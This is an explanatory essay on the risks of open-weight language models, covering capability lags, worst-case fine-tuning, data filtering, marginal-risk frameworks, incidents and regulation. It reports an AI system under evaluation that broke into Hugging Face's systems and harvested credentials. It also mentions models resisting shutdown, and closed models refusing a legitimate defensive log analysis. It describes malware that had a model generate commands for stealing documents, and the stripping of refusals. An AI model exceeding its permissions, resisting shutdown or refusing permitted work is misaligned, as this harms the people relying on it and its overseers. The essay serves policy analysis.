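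Stronger refusals would help only a little once the weights are public, because anyone with enough hardware to modify the model can remove the refusals for a tiny fraction of the training cost. Kumari reports that Anthropic altered GLM-5.3 so that it refused less but still did most of its normal work. CAISI had found GLM-5.2 potentially harder to trick than other Chinese open-weight models, but NIST (2026) adds that people who host an open-weight model themselves can circumvent its safeguards, however robust they are against clever prompts.

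Safeguards in open-weight models still have some use. Many people use these models through a hosting company, which can keep the filters on, and refusals may deter casual users who don't know how to change a model. Safeguards offer much less protection against skilled attackers, who are also most able to use a model like GLM-5.3 for harm.

### Estimates of the gap between open and closed models

If published weights can't carry reliable safeguards, it matters how soon an open-weight model matches the most dangerous closed ones. Several groups have estimated the lag in months:

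| Who made the estimate | Open-weight model | What the tests covered | Lag (months) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | The best available | General ability | About 4 |
| NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro* (2026) | DeepSeek V4 Pro | General ability | About 8 |
| CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) | GLM-5.2 | General ability | About 6 |
| The same assessment | GLM-5.2 | Hacking | About 4 |
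| AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* | GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro | Hacking | 4 to 7 |
| CAISI, September 2026 | GLM-5.3 | Hacking | About 4 |

AISI is the UK's AI Security Institute. Epoch AI is a research group that combines many benchmarks into one index. CAISI's two figures for GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, come from matching it with closed models that performed similarly, GPT-5.2 (December 2025) on general ability and Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) on hacking.

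To turn a difference in scores into months, researchers look for the date when the best closed model had the open model's score. If closed models improve steadily, this amounts to

$$\text{lag}=\frac{\text{closed score}-\text{open score}}{\text{monthly improvement of closed models}}.$$

In a fast-improving field such as hacking, an open model can be only a short time behind closed models even when the difference in ability is large. An open model that is 6 points behind on a test is four months behind if closed models gain 1.5 points a month, but eight months behind if they gain 0.75 points a month. On CAISI's scale, a gap of 400 points multiplies the odds of solving a task by ten, so if one model solves a task half the time, a model 400 points higher solves it 91% of the time.

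How far open-weight models lag also depends on the type of task. AISI used two kinds of hacking test, according to The Decoder. The first was a set of 70 separate tasks, from non-technical work to expert problems. GLM-5.2 matched Claude Opus 4.6 on these, a lag of four months, and DeepSeek V4-Pro matched Claude Opus 4.5, a lag of five months. The second was a simulated attack on a company network with 32 steps and about 20 machines, which AISI thinks would take a human expert about 20 hours. GLM-5.2 only matched Opus 4.5, from November 2025, on this test, a lag of about seven months.

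Long attacks require a model to sustain a plan as well as know about security, and AISI couldn't tell which of these GLM-5.2 lacked. AISI treats the seven-month figure as weaker evidence because it had fewer long-attack scenarios. It also thinks it may have slightly underestimated the open models because it hadn't tuned its setup for them.

The measured lag between open and closed models can vary by several months depending on the date of measurement, and it looks worse for defenders just after a strong open release than just before one. An open model is closest to the frontier on the day it comes out, and falls further behind each time a closed developer releases something better. GLM-5.2 was about four months behind on hacking in June. By the time Z.ai published GLM-5.3's weights at the end of August, GLM-5.2 was more than six months behind, and the new model reduced the lag to about four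 months again.

AISI's comparison over time is therefore more informative than any single figure. AISI measured a lag of six to ten months on hacking through most of 2025, so the gap has probably narrowed. The range in the table doesn't contradict this, because CAISI's eight-month estimate is for general ability and a different model.

### What the lag gives defenders

Developers of closed models can help defenders find and repair flaws before anyone can download a model with the same skills. Anthropic tried this through Project Glasswing, which gave only trusted organizations access to Mythos Preview. Fasano and colleagues say those organizations found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in important software. GLM-5.3 came out about four months after the programme began.

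Four months may not be enough, because a flaw still has to be fixed after it is found. Security researchers commonly give a software maker 90 days to fix a flaw before they publish it, and users then have to install the update. If the repair takes 90 days and a hospital takes another two months to install it, the hospital is exposed for about five months, which is longer than a four-month lag but within a seven-month one. Z.ai's two-week delay gave partners time to examine the model and perhaps repair some urgent flaws, but not enough time to protect most users of the affected software.

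The lag also helps only those defenders who get access to the closed model. According to Baptista and Chen, Z.ai argued when it launched GLM-5.3 that small security teams and open-source developers should have advanced defensive tools too, and that a few closed-model companies shouldn't control them. GLM-5.3 may have been the first model this strong available to a volunteer who maintains a widely used program and was not part of Glasswing, but attackers got it on the same day.

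### OpenAI's worst-case study of gpt-oss

Most of the tests described so far used a model as its developer released it. Such tests can underestimate the danger, because other people can train the weights further. The step from GLM-5.2 to GLM-5.3 shows how much additional training can add to a model's capabilities, although few attackers could match Z.ai's data and computing power.

OpenAI tried to estimate this danger before it released gpt-oss in August 2025. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) trained the larger gpt-oss model to be as dangerous as they could in biology and hacking, as a well-equipped attacker might. For biology, they used reinforcement learning on tasks related to creating biological threats and let the model search the web. For hacking, they trained it on capture-the-flag challenges, in which the model has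 to break into a practice system to find hidden text. They then compared the result with OpenAI's closed o3 model and with other companies' open-weight models.

Even after this training, gpt-oss did worse than o3. OpenAI had rated o3 below "High" in both fields, "High" being the level on its own risk scale at which it requires stronger safeguards. The modified gpt-oss may have been slightly more capable in biology than other open-weight models, but it did not substantially advance the frontier. OpenAI said these results contributed to its decision to publish the weights.

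Training the model as an attacker would, then testing it, is a much better design than testing only the released version, because it measures what a capable opponent could produce. The conclusion still depends on OpenAI's judgment that o3 was safe enough, and on the team having trained the model about as well as an attacker ever could. Training methods keep improving while the weights stay available. The biology tests measured answers on a computer, not whether a person could use them in a laboratory. OpenAI was also deciding whether to release its own product, though it had outside experts review the method.

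The comparison with existing open models estimates marginal risk, the risk a release adds to what people could already do. Several releases could each pass this test by being only slightly stronger than the last, even if the total increase was large.

### Filtering dangerous knowledge out of the training data

OpenAI had also removed some hazardous biology from gpt-oss's pretraining text. The idea is that an attacker can easily undo a model's refusals, but has to teach it anything it never learned. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025), a study by EleutherAI, AISI and the University of Oxford, tested how well such filtering works.

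Researchers trained several models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch, some on ordinary text and others on filtered text. The filter first looked for documents containing terms common in dangerous biology. A small classifier then judged many of those documents in more detail, so that the filter would discard fewer harmless pages that mentioned a virus. Filtering used less than 1% of the computing needed for the whole training run.

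The team then tried to teach the filtered models the missing material, but the models resisted up to 10,000 steps of further training on 300 million tokens of text about biological threats. Earlier safeguards, added after pretraining, had mostly failed within a few dozen steps. The researchers saw no loss of ability on unrelated subjects.

The models had been trained on about 550 billion tokens, more than 1,800 times those 300 million, so a determined group with more text and computing power could presumably go further. The protection makes misuse harder but not impossible. The study also used test questions as a proxy for dangerous expertise, and a model that fails them can still give some help to a person who already knows the field.

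O'Brien, Casper and colleagues found that filtered models could use the missing information when it was supplied in the prompt. A model connected to a search engine could therefore recover some of what the filter had removed, if it was online. For this reason, the researchers recommend combining filtering with other safeguards.

*Shaping Capabilities with Token-Level Data Filtering* (Rathi and Radford, 2026) tested a more precise filter, which removes individual tokens instead of whole documents. The study used ordinary medicine as a harmless substitute for a dangerous subject. Token filtering removed the unwanted knowledge with less damage to related subjects than document filtering, and it worked better as the models got larger. The largest filtered model was about as good at medicine as an unfiltered one trained with 1/7,000 of the compute. These models were smaller than those in *Deep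 Ignorance*, so it is uncertain whether the trend continues up to the size of GLM-5.3.

Filtering pretraining text seems better suited to biology than to hacking. A developer can leave out specialized texts on dangerous pathogens and still have a good general model, but the knowledge needed to exploit a program overlaps heavily with the knowledge needed to write and repair one. Z.ai also improved GLM-5.3's hacking through practice after pretraining, a stage that such filtering doesn't cover.

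## Reports of use after release and the dispute over marginal risk

Capability tests don't measure what people have done with open-weight models or what the same people would have done without them. The difference between the two is the marginal risk. Reports of real attacks should help in estimating it, but so far they include few clear cases involving open-weight language models, and they probably miss some.

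### The six steps of the framework

In *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (2024), Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues set out six steps for estimating marginal risk, one kind of misuse at a time. They adapted the steps from threat modelling, which computer-security specialists use to work out who might attack a system and how.

1. Identify the threat: who would misuse the model, how, and with what resources. A lone hacker and a state agency work differently.
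2. Estimate the existing risk, meaning how much of this harm happens without open models.
3. List the existing defences, such as spam filters or laws against the harmful material.
4. Look for evidence of marginal risk, given the risk and the defences already there.
5. Ask how easily people could defend against the new risk, including with the help of the same models.
6. State the uncertainties and assumptions.

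Under this approach, an open model that gives out biological information adds no risk if the same information is on Wikipedia. Kapoor and colleagues checked seven earlier studies of misuse against the steps and found six incomplete. They concluded that none of the six on its own established an added risk, not that the studies were wrong.

They also assessed two cases and reached opposite conclusions. They judged the marginal risk low for automated searches for software flaws. Attackers and defenders already had tools for this, such as fuzzers, which feed a program odd inputs until it crashes, and defenders could run them on their own code first. They judged the risk considerable for fake sexual images of real people. People had made such images in Photoshop for years, but a fine-tuned open image model lets someone with no skill make them of a particular person, sometimes on a phone. There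 were already victims, and nobody could withdraw the models.

The low rating for software flaws may be out of date. Kapoor and colleagues assumed that defenders would keep better access to the best tools, and that the balance between attack and defence would not change dramatically as models improved. GLM-5.3, which can build working exploits, became available to attackers and most defenders on the same day. Because the 2024 analysis stated its assumptions, it is easy to see which part needs redoing.

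The marginal risk of a release also depends heavily on what it is compared with. GLM-5.3 gives an attacker much more help than web search does. It adds two months' improvement over GLM-5.2, and it may add less over a closed model whose safeguards an attacker can get around. Kapoor and colleagues allow any of these comparisons, so two people can follow all six steps honestly and still disagree.

They acknowledge that the framework can't settle whether to release a model, because it doesn't weigh the risk against the benefits of release or consider the harms of withholding the model. It also can't cover dangers that nobody has thought of. Even so, the first International AI Safety Report, written by a large panel led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and published in January 2025, described a broad consensus that people should judge openness by its marginal risk.

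### LAMEHUG and other misuse

The best-documented attack with an open-weight language model used LAMEHUG, malware that Ukraine's computer emergency response team, CERT-UA, reported in July 2025. The attackers emailed government officials a ZIP file containing the malware. According to The Hacker News (2025), the malware came in three versions, one disguised as an "uncensored" AI image generator.

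Once an official opened the file, the program sent pre-written requests to Alibaba's Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct through Hugging Face's online service. The model replied with one-line Windows commands for collecting system information and copying documents from particular folders. According to MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of hacking techniques, the program ran the commands and sent the files to the attackers. CERT-UA linked the attack with moderate confidence to APT28, a hacking group that Western governments attribute to Russian military intelligence.

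Here is how the six steps might apply:

| Step | LAMEHUG |
| --- | --- |
| Threat | A state-backed group stealing documents from Ukrainian officials |
| Existing risk | High, since such groups stole documents by email long before language models |
| Existing defences | Email filters, antivirus software, checks on outgoing connections |
| Marginal risk | Probably small, because the attackers could have written the commands themselves |
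| New defences | Watch for unexpected connections to model services; the host can cancel the attackers' access |
| Uncertainty | Moderate confidence about who did it; no comparison with the same malware without a model |

The model may have helped the malware avoid detection a little, since antivirus programs often look for known commands and a model can word the same command differently each time. But the malware looks more like an experiment than an improvement, because it stopped working if it couldn't reach Hugging Face, which is a strange weakness in a spying tool.

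An earlier case is WormGPT, a paid chatbot advertised on crime forums in 2023. The security company SlashNext reported that the chatbot's maker had built it on GPT-J, an open-weight model from EleutherAI. SlashNext also reported that WormGPT wrote a persuasive email pressing an account manager to pay a fake invoice. The open model gave criminals fluent text without refusals. However, a fraudulent invoice email looks much like an ordinary one, so a closed chatbot might well have written the same email.

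The misuse of image models that Kapoor and colleagues describe is much stronger evidence of marginal risk. Many people used the models for something they couldn't easily have done before, and filters on closed services would have stopped some of those people. Neither LAMEHUG nor WormGPT shows anything comparable for language models. Both also used models far weaker than GLM-5.3, so they are poor evidence of what attackers could do with the open models of late 2026.

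### Hugging Face's investigation of the July 2026 intrusion

In July 2026 an AI system broke into Hugging Face's computers. It uploaded a malicious dataset that ran code on a data-processing machine, then collected passwords and access keys and spread to several internal clusters over a weekend. The log of its actions had more than 17,000 entries.

Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) says that the company first tried to analyse the log with leading closed models, but the providers' safeguards blocked the requests because they contained real attack commands. Staff then ran the open-weight GLM-5.2 on the company's own machines. They reconstructed the attack in hours rather than the days they would have expected, without sending the stolen credentials in the log outside the company.

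At the time, Hugging Face didn't know what model the attacker had used. On 21 July, OpenAI (2026) identified its own models, which it had been evaluating, as the cause. So in this case the defender used an open model against closed ones.

David Sacks, formerly the Trump administration's AI adviser, quickly cited the case as an argument against restricting American models. "The guardrails actually impaired defensive security", he wrote, according to Fortune (2026). But Hugging Face said its experience was not an argument against safety measures on hosted models. It advised having a capable model tested and ready before an attack.

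The benefit of GLM-5.2 should be judged by the same test as the harm from LAMEHUG. Without GLM-5.2, Hugging Face could have used a weaker open model, worked more slowly, or asked a provider to lift its restrictions. Providers could avoid the delay by approving security teams in advance, though those teams would still have to send stolen passwords to another company. Hugging Face's business is also sharing models, and it has the hardware to run a large one, which a small business under attack may not have. Still, the benefit of GLM-5.2 to Hugging Face is easier to see than the benefit of Qwen to LAMEHUG's developers, because the closed models had refused the task.

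### Why private misuse rarely gets into the record

People can run an open-weight model on their own computers, on rented general-purpose machines, or through a company that hosts the model. Kapoor and colleagues point out that the developer sees none of this use by default. A company that hosts the model knows which model its customers are using and may keep logs.

LAMEHUG used a model on a hosting company's servers and left traces there. The security firm Cato Networks estimates, in an analysis reproduced by the AI Incident Database, that the attackers used about 270 Hugging Face access tokens. If the attackers had run the model on their own server, nobody else would have had a log of the requests, although investigators could still have found the prompts inside the malware.

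Suppose that in one year attackers misuse closed models 100 times and misuse privately run open models 100 times. If outsiders learn of half the closed-model cases but only 5% of the open-model cases, the public record will contain 50 cases with closed models and five with open ones. Open models would seem ten times safer despite equal misuse. The small number of known cases is therefore weak evidence that open-weight models are safe. It also isn't evidence that many cases are hidden, which only other sources, such as seized computers or victims' own investigations, could show.

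Reports of misuse can also be false alarms. In August 2025 the security company ESET announced that it had discovered PromptLock, apparently the first ransomware (software that locks a victim's files for payment) to use a language model. It ran OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss-20b. Researchers at New York University then recognised it as a prototype they had built for a study, so it should not be counted as an attack.

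### Recall and monitoring

The simplest objection to publishing weights is that nobody can take them back. Even the strongest supporters of open release accept this, but they reply that closed models aren't perfectly safe either, because attackers can steal the weights and users can get past the safeguards.

That is true, but it only partly answers the objection. If a closed model turns out to be more dangerous than its developer thought, the developer can restrict it the same day. An open release can be delayed but not undone, which is a good reason to finish the tests first and to let a small group of researchers and defenders try the model before everyone else. It is a weaker reason to withhold a model no stronger than those already available to everyone.

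The 2026 International AI Safety Report recognises the research and commercial benefits of open weights, especially for people with few resources, but warns that people can use such models where nobody is monitoring them and can remove the safeguards more easily. Supporters reply that people often use the models this way to protect privacy. For example, a hospital can keep its patients' records on its own machines, as Hugging Face did with its passwords.

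Monitoring also has limits. Kapoor and colleagues note that searching for software flaws isn't necessarily misuse, so a provider has to guess at the user's intentions, and the providers that blocked Hugging Face guessed wrong. OpenAI could later trace the intrusion to its own models, which would have been much harder with a model on a private server, but Hugging Face, not OpenAI, detected the attack.

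### Small increases that add up

A marginal-risk rule can let risk accumulate over a series of releases. Suppose every developer may publish a model that raises some risk by up to 10% over the strongest open model available. Ten successive releases at that limit would raise the risk to 1.1¹⁰, or about 2.6, times its starting level without breaking the rule. A rule that capped the total increase at 50% above a fixed starting point would have stopped the fifth release.

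In December 2026 DeepSeek published a policy that partly deals with this. TechNode's *DeepSeek sets safety conditions for releasing its most capable model weights* (2026) describes three tiers, which DeepSeek applies separately to cyberattacks, chemical and biological risks, harmful manipulation and loss of control:

| New model's ability in one risk area | Condition for publishing the weights |
| --- | --- |
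| Below the strongest open-weight reference model | None beyond the assessment |
| Equal to or above that reference | Further analysis, mitigation and approval |
| At the global frontier | Documented evidence of a sufficient safety margin below DeepSeek's red lines |

DeepSeek also has to test the model without the filters it runs on its own service, which is an improvement on testing it with them.

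But the boundaries between the tiers move. When another company publishes a stronger open model, the first tier expands to include models that would have needed approval the day before. The frontier also moves, so a model that is always four months behind the best closed systems would never reach the third tier, even if it could do everything that had worried people about those systems four months earlier. Only the red lines are fixed in principle. According to the Bulgarian news article *И в Китай се разтревожиха за безопасността*, DeepSeek says the red lines rest mainly on expert judgment, and it documents the safety margin internally. Outsiders may therefore find the margin hard to check.

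Measuring risk from a fixed starting point can attribute to a new model risks that older ones have already created. Withholding the eleventh model in the example achieves little if it is no stronger than the tenth. A company deciding whether to release a model can therefore reasonably compare it with its predecessor. Governments also need the comparison with a fixed date, because they have to decide how much more protection hospitals and water companies need after all the releases combined.

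### Publishing weights and publishing methods

Another objection is that papers such as DeepSeek's help every developer, including careless ones. People often confuse this with the objection to publishing weights, which involves different groups and different kinds of harm.

| | Weights | Methods |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Who gains most | People who can run or fine-tune a model but couldn't train one | Developers with computing power and skilled staff |
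| Main danger | Direct misuse | Faster progress by developers who test poorly or work in secret |
| Testing before publication | Possible, if difficult | Very difficult, because the effect depends on what others build |
| Ways to reduce the danger | Filter the training data, delay, give vetted users access first | Leave out details or publish later |

The GRPO formula gives almost no help to a thief who wants to break into a bank, because using it requires a good base model, a large set of problems and a lot of chips. Scott Alexander makes a similar point in a footnote to *Open Questions On Open Weights*, published on Astral Codex Ten. He objected to OpenAI's original plan to be open because he expected AI to consist of algorithms that anyone could copy and improve. Since progress turned out to depend so much on computing power, most people who download a model can use it but can't become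 a leading laboratory.

A published method can save a well-equipped laboratory months of work. The replications of R1 suggest that papers give only part of this help, because ByteDance's team got a poor result from plain GRPO and had to work out the rest. The team then published its own improvements, so later laboratories have more to build on. But publication also let outsiders find the length bias in GRPO, and safety researchers share their methods in the same way. Careful developers gain from the papers too, and there is no good measure of whether they gain more than careless ones.

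The separation isn't perfect, because weights can also help other developers. Many Chinese laboratories began by building on Meta's Llama and its architecture, according to Stanford HAI's *Beyond DeepSeek*. A new method could also matter to small groups if it made training much cheaper. But the case against publishing methods like GRPO is mostly about the speed of AI progress, so evidence about hackers or bioterrorists does little to support it.

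### The July 2026 letter

These arguments became a public dispute in July 2026, after Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 performed nearly as well as the best American models at a much lower cost. Reports followed that parts of the Trump administration wanted to restrict Chinese models. On 24 July a group of companies published an open letter, Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), asking the US government to avoid premature restrictions on open models.

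The reported number of signatories varies widely, mainly because companies kept joining. Fortune (2026) counted 25 on the first day. PPC Land gives 77 in its report on Anthropic's reply three days later, and Willison (2026), in *Open letters about AI development*, gives 235 on 2 August. By 3 August Microsoft listed more than 270, including Google, Meta, Amazon and OpenAI, which signed late.

The signatories argue that open weights make AI cheaper, increase competition and free customers from depending on one supplier. On safety, they accept that nobody can recall weights once they are released, but say that defenders need models as capable as the attackers' and that many outside researchers can find and fix weaknesses. Many signatories have a commercial interest in open weights. Nvidia sells the chips needed to run open models, and Microsoft and Amazon rent out computers.

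The comparison with open-source software is the weaker part of their safety argument. Someone who finds a flaw in an open-source program can read the code, correct it and send everyone the fix. A model's weights are billions of numbers that nobody can read like code. If researchers find that a model gives dangerous help, the developer can publish a safer version, but a criminal can keep using the old one. Outside research on open models is valuable, as the work on emergent misalignment shows, but mainly for improving later models.

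### Dario Amodei's response

Anthropic did not sign. In a post for Anthropic on 27 July, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, denied that the company had ever called for a ban and described open-weight models without dangerous capabilities as "a public good".

His greatest fear is that an authoritarian government will build the most powerful AI and use it for military superiority or repression. Open weights hardly matter for this, since such a government could train a model in secret. His second concern is misuse and models that escape human control, and he thinks open weights may be riskier here. But he argues that banning American businesses from using Chinese models wouldn't help, because the likely misusers are terrorists and criminals, not legitimate businesses. He proposes tighter controls on selling chips to China, action against large-scale distillation, and mandatory safety tests for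 all sufficiently capable models, open or closed.

Amodei disagrees with the signatories about whether wide access favours defenders. With software, a defender can use the same model to find and repair a flaw. In biology, he worries that a model might help someone turn a virus into a weapon quickly, while making and distributing a vaccine would take years even in the best case. This seems a strong reason not to generalise from hacking to biology, but it doesn't establish that current open models can give such help. Amodei wants to settle that by testing.

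Amodei's proposal leaves open what happens to an open model that fails the test. A company can put a closed model behind better filters and test it again, but if no reliable safeguards exist for published weights, failing could amount to a ban on publishing the model. Alexander noticed the same ambiguity and pointed out that people in the industry expected open models to have dangerous hacking abilities within a year. Anthropic's tests of GLM-5.3 two months later suggest that this estimate was, if anything, too long. Amodei has some hope for better safeguards, including a method for training models in separate parts that Anthropic developed with AE Studio. Mandatory tests that are harder for open models to pass would also help Anthropic's business.

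### The dispute over distillation

Distillation matters in this argument because it lets a laboratory train its own model on the answers of a competitor's closed model. According to Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026), the Trump administration considered sanctions against Chinese laboratories accused of stealing American research in this way.

The two sides are closer on distillation than the headlines suggested. The signatories defend it as an ordinary technique but accept that unlawful copying from closed models is a legitimate concern, and they want targeted legal and commercial remedies for it. Amodei agrees with those remedies. He adds that distillation lets Chinese developers make up for having fewer chips and come within a few months of the American frontier, though not overtake it.

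DeepSeek's comparison of distillation with reinforcement learning supports part of this. But R1 was far stronger than the small model trained on its answers, and DeepSeek could query it freely, so the experiment doesn't show how much a leading laboratory gains by copying a rival of similar strength.

The effect of any law on researchers would depend on its details. Open-R1, Light-R1 and similar projects had DeepSeek's permission to train on R1's answers, so a law against taking answers from closed models in breach of their terms would not affect them. A broad restriction on training one model with another's answers would make much of their work illegal.

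### Scott Alexander's neutrality

Alexander shares many fears about advanced AI but is neutral on open weights. He doubts that open release can last, but he doesn't think a campaign against it is worth the effort now. He thinks people resist precautions against future disasters and then react strongly to the first small one. He would therefore save early action for dangers that give no warning, such as a takeover by a superintelligent AI, which would hide its plans until it was ready.

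He thinks hacking will give plenty of warning, because criminals will do billions of dollars of damage and governments will act long before the internet collapses. He worries more about biological attacks, but expects AI to make them twice as deadly before it makes them a thousand times as deadly, so that a small attack would provoke a ban in time.

Whether a warning would come in time depends on how fast AI improves and how often people attempt attacks with it. Going from twice to a thousand times as effective takes about nine doublings. If each doubling took four months, the increase would take three years. If AI-assisted attacks happened at random times and averaged one a year, the chance of at least one in that period would be 95%. If each doubling took one month, the chance would be 53%. Nobody knows the real figures. Alexander concedes that progress might be too fast for the warnings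 to come in time, though he thinks AI would probably make attacks more frequent as well as more deadly.

He says less about recalling published models, which is a problem for his argument. A ban after the first attack would prevent the release of stronger models, but every model already published would remain available. The plan works only if the model used in that attack, and every other model released by then, is still far from capable of causing a catastrophe.

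### Concentration of power

Alexander also takes seriously the argument that open weights protect people's independence. If AI becomes essential to work and public life, people who can run their own models will have more freedom than those who must accept a few companies' terms.

Kapoor and colleagues give a more limited version of this argument. They estimate that training the Llama 2 models would have cost about $6 million in rented computing. Other companies could avoid that cost by using Meta's weights, but they would still need chips and data centres, so open models are unlikely to weaken the few firms that dominate those markets.

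*Democratising AI* (2023), by the AI governance researcher Elizabeth Seger and her colleagues, helps to explain this disagreement by separating four meanings of "democratisation": more people using AI, more people developing it, a wider share of the profits, and more say in how it is governed. Open weights help most with use and development. They do less for governance, since the company still decides alone what to train and whether to release it, even though its decisions affect everyone else. Someone who fears concentrated power could therefore support open weights for most models and still want public control over releases of the most dangerous ones.

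### European, American and Chinese rules

The European Union has the clearest rules. Its AI Act exempts developers of open-source general-purpose models from the technical documentation that other developers must prepare for regulators and for companies using their models. Open-source developers must still have a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data.

The European Commission's 2025 guidelines exclude licences that forbid commercial use or require large users to get separate permission, so Kimi K3.1 Pro and Mistral Large 4 probably don't qualify for the exemption. The exemption also doesn't cover models with systemic risk, which the Act presumes for any model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations, although the Commission can designate smaller ones. Developers of models with systemic risk have to assess and reduce serious risks and report serious incidents, which is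 hard when other people run the model on their own machines.

Training computation is commonly estimated at six operations per active parameter per token. DeepSeek-V3 has 37 billion active parameters and trained on 14.8 trillion tokens, so its total is 6 × 37 billion × 14.8 trillion, or about 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations. That is about a third of the 10²⁵ limit, and R1's reinforcement learning added only a little. A model with 104 billion active parameters, like Kimi K3.1 Pro, would reach the limit after about 16 trillion tokens.

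Most university groups fall well below these thresholds. The Act also excludes models developed and used solely for scientific research. Under the guidelines, someone who modifies an existing model normally takes on the developer's duties only if the modification uses more than a third of the computation used to train the original. R1-style training on top of DeepSeek-V3 used about a twentieth of V3's training computation.

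American policy is less settled. In 2024 the Commerce Department recommended monitoring open-weight models instead of restricting them. Fortune reported that in June 2026 the Trump administration used export controls against two closed models, Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5, after reports that users could bypass Fable's safeguards against hacking. One proposal made after Kimi K3's release would ban American companies from using Chinese open-weight models. Such a ban could have stopped Hugging Face, an American company, from using GLM-5.2 to investigate the intrusion into its systems. Amodei mentions industry proposals to test only the most capable models, which would exempt academic releases.

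Restricting weights faces practical and legal obstacles. Khawam (2026), in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, thinks export controls can still help after weights are published, but only at the right chokepoints. American export rules generally exempt published research, including papers such as DeepSeek's. Vagle (2026), in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, considers it unclear whether weights count as speech under the US Constitution, but argues that any licensing system should include free-speech protections anyway.

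The dispute continued in November. Meyers (2026), in *Where the Weight Lies*, asked whether a ban could be carried out. The libertarian Cato Institute argued in *Open Source AI May Be a Solution, Not a Threat* that government restriction was a greater danger than the models. That may be true of most open models, but the article discusses the security risk in general terms, and the case for restrictions rests on a few very capable models.

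China has encouraged open release, and until recently its rules dealt mainly with online services for the Chinese public. Chinese developers have published little about safety. According to a count by the research firm SemiAnalysis, cited in the Bulgarian article, only 3.6% of 857 models from nine leading companies (about 31) came with published safety test results.

This began to change in 2026. In September, China's cybersecurity standards committee published the third version of its AI safety framework, which warns that the most powerful models may get around their safeguards and resist being shut down. Alibaba and Tencent released advanced models with reduced hacking abilities, and DeepSeek's policy followed in December. DeepSeek says it remains committed to open weights. If it follows the policy, researchers will probably still be able to download most of its models, but they may have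 to wait for or do without those that match the world's best at hacking or biology.
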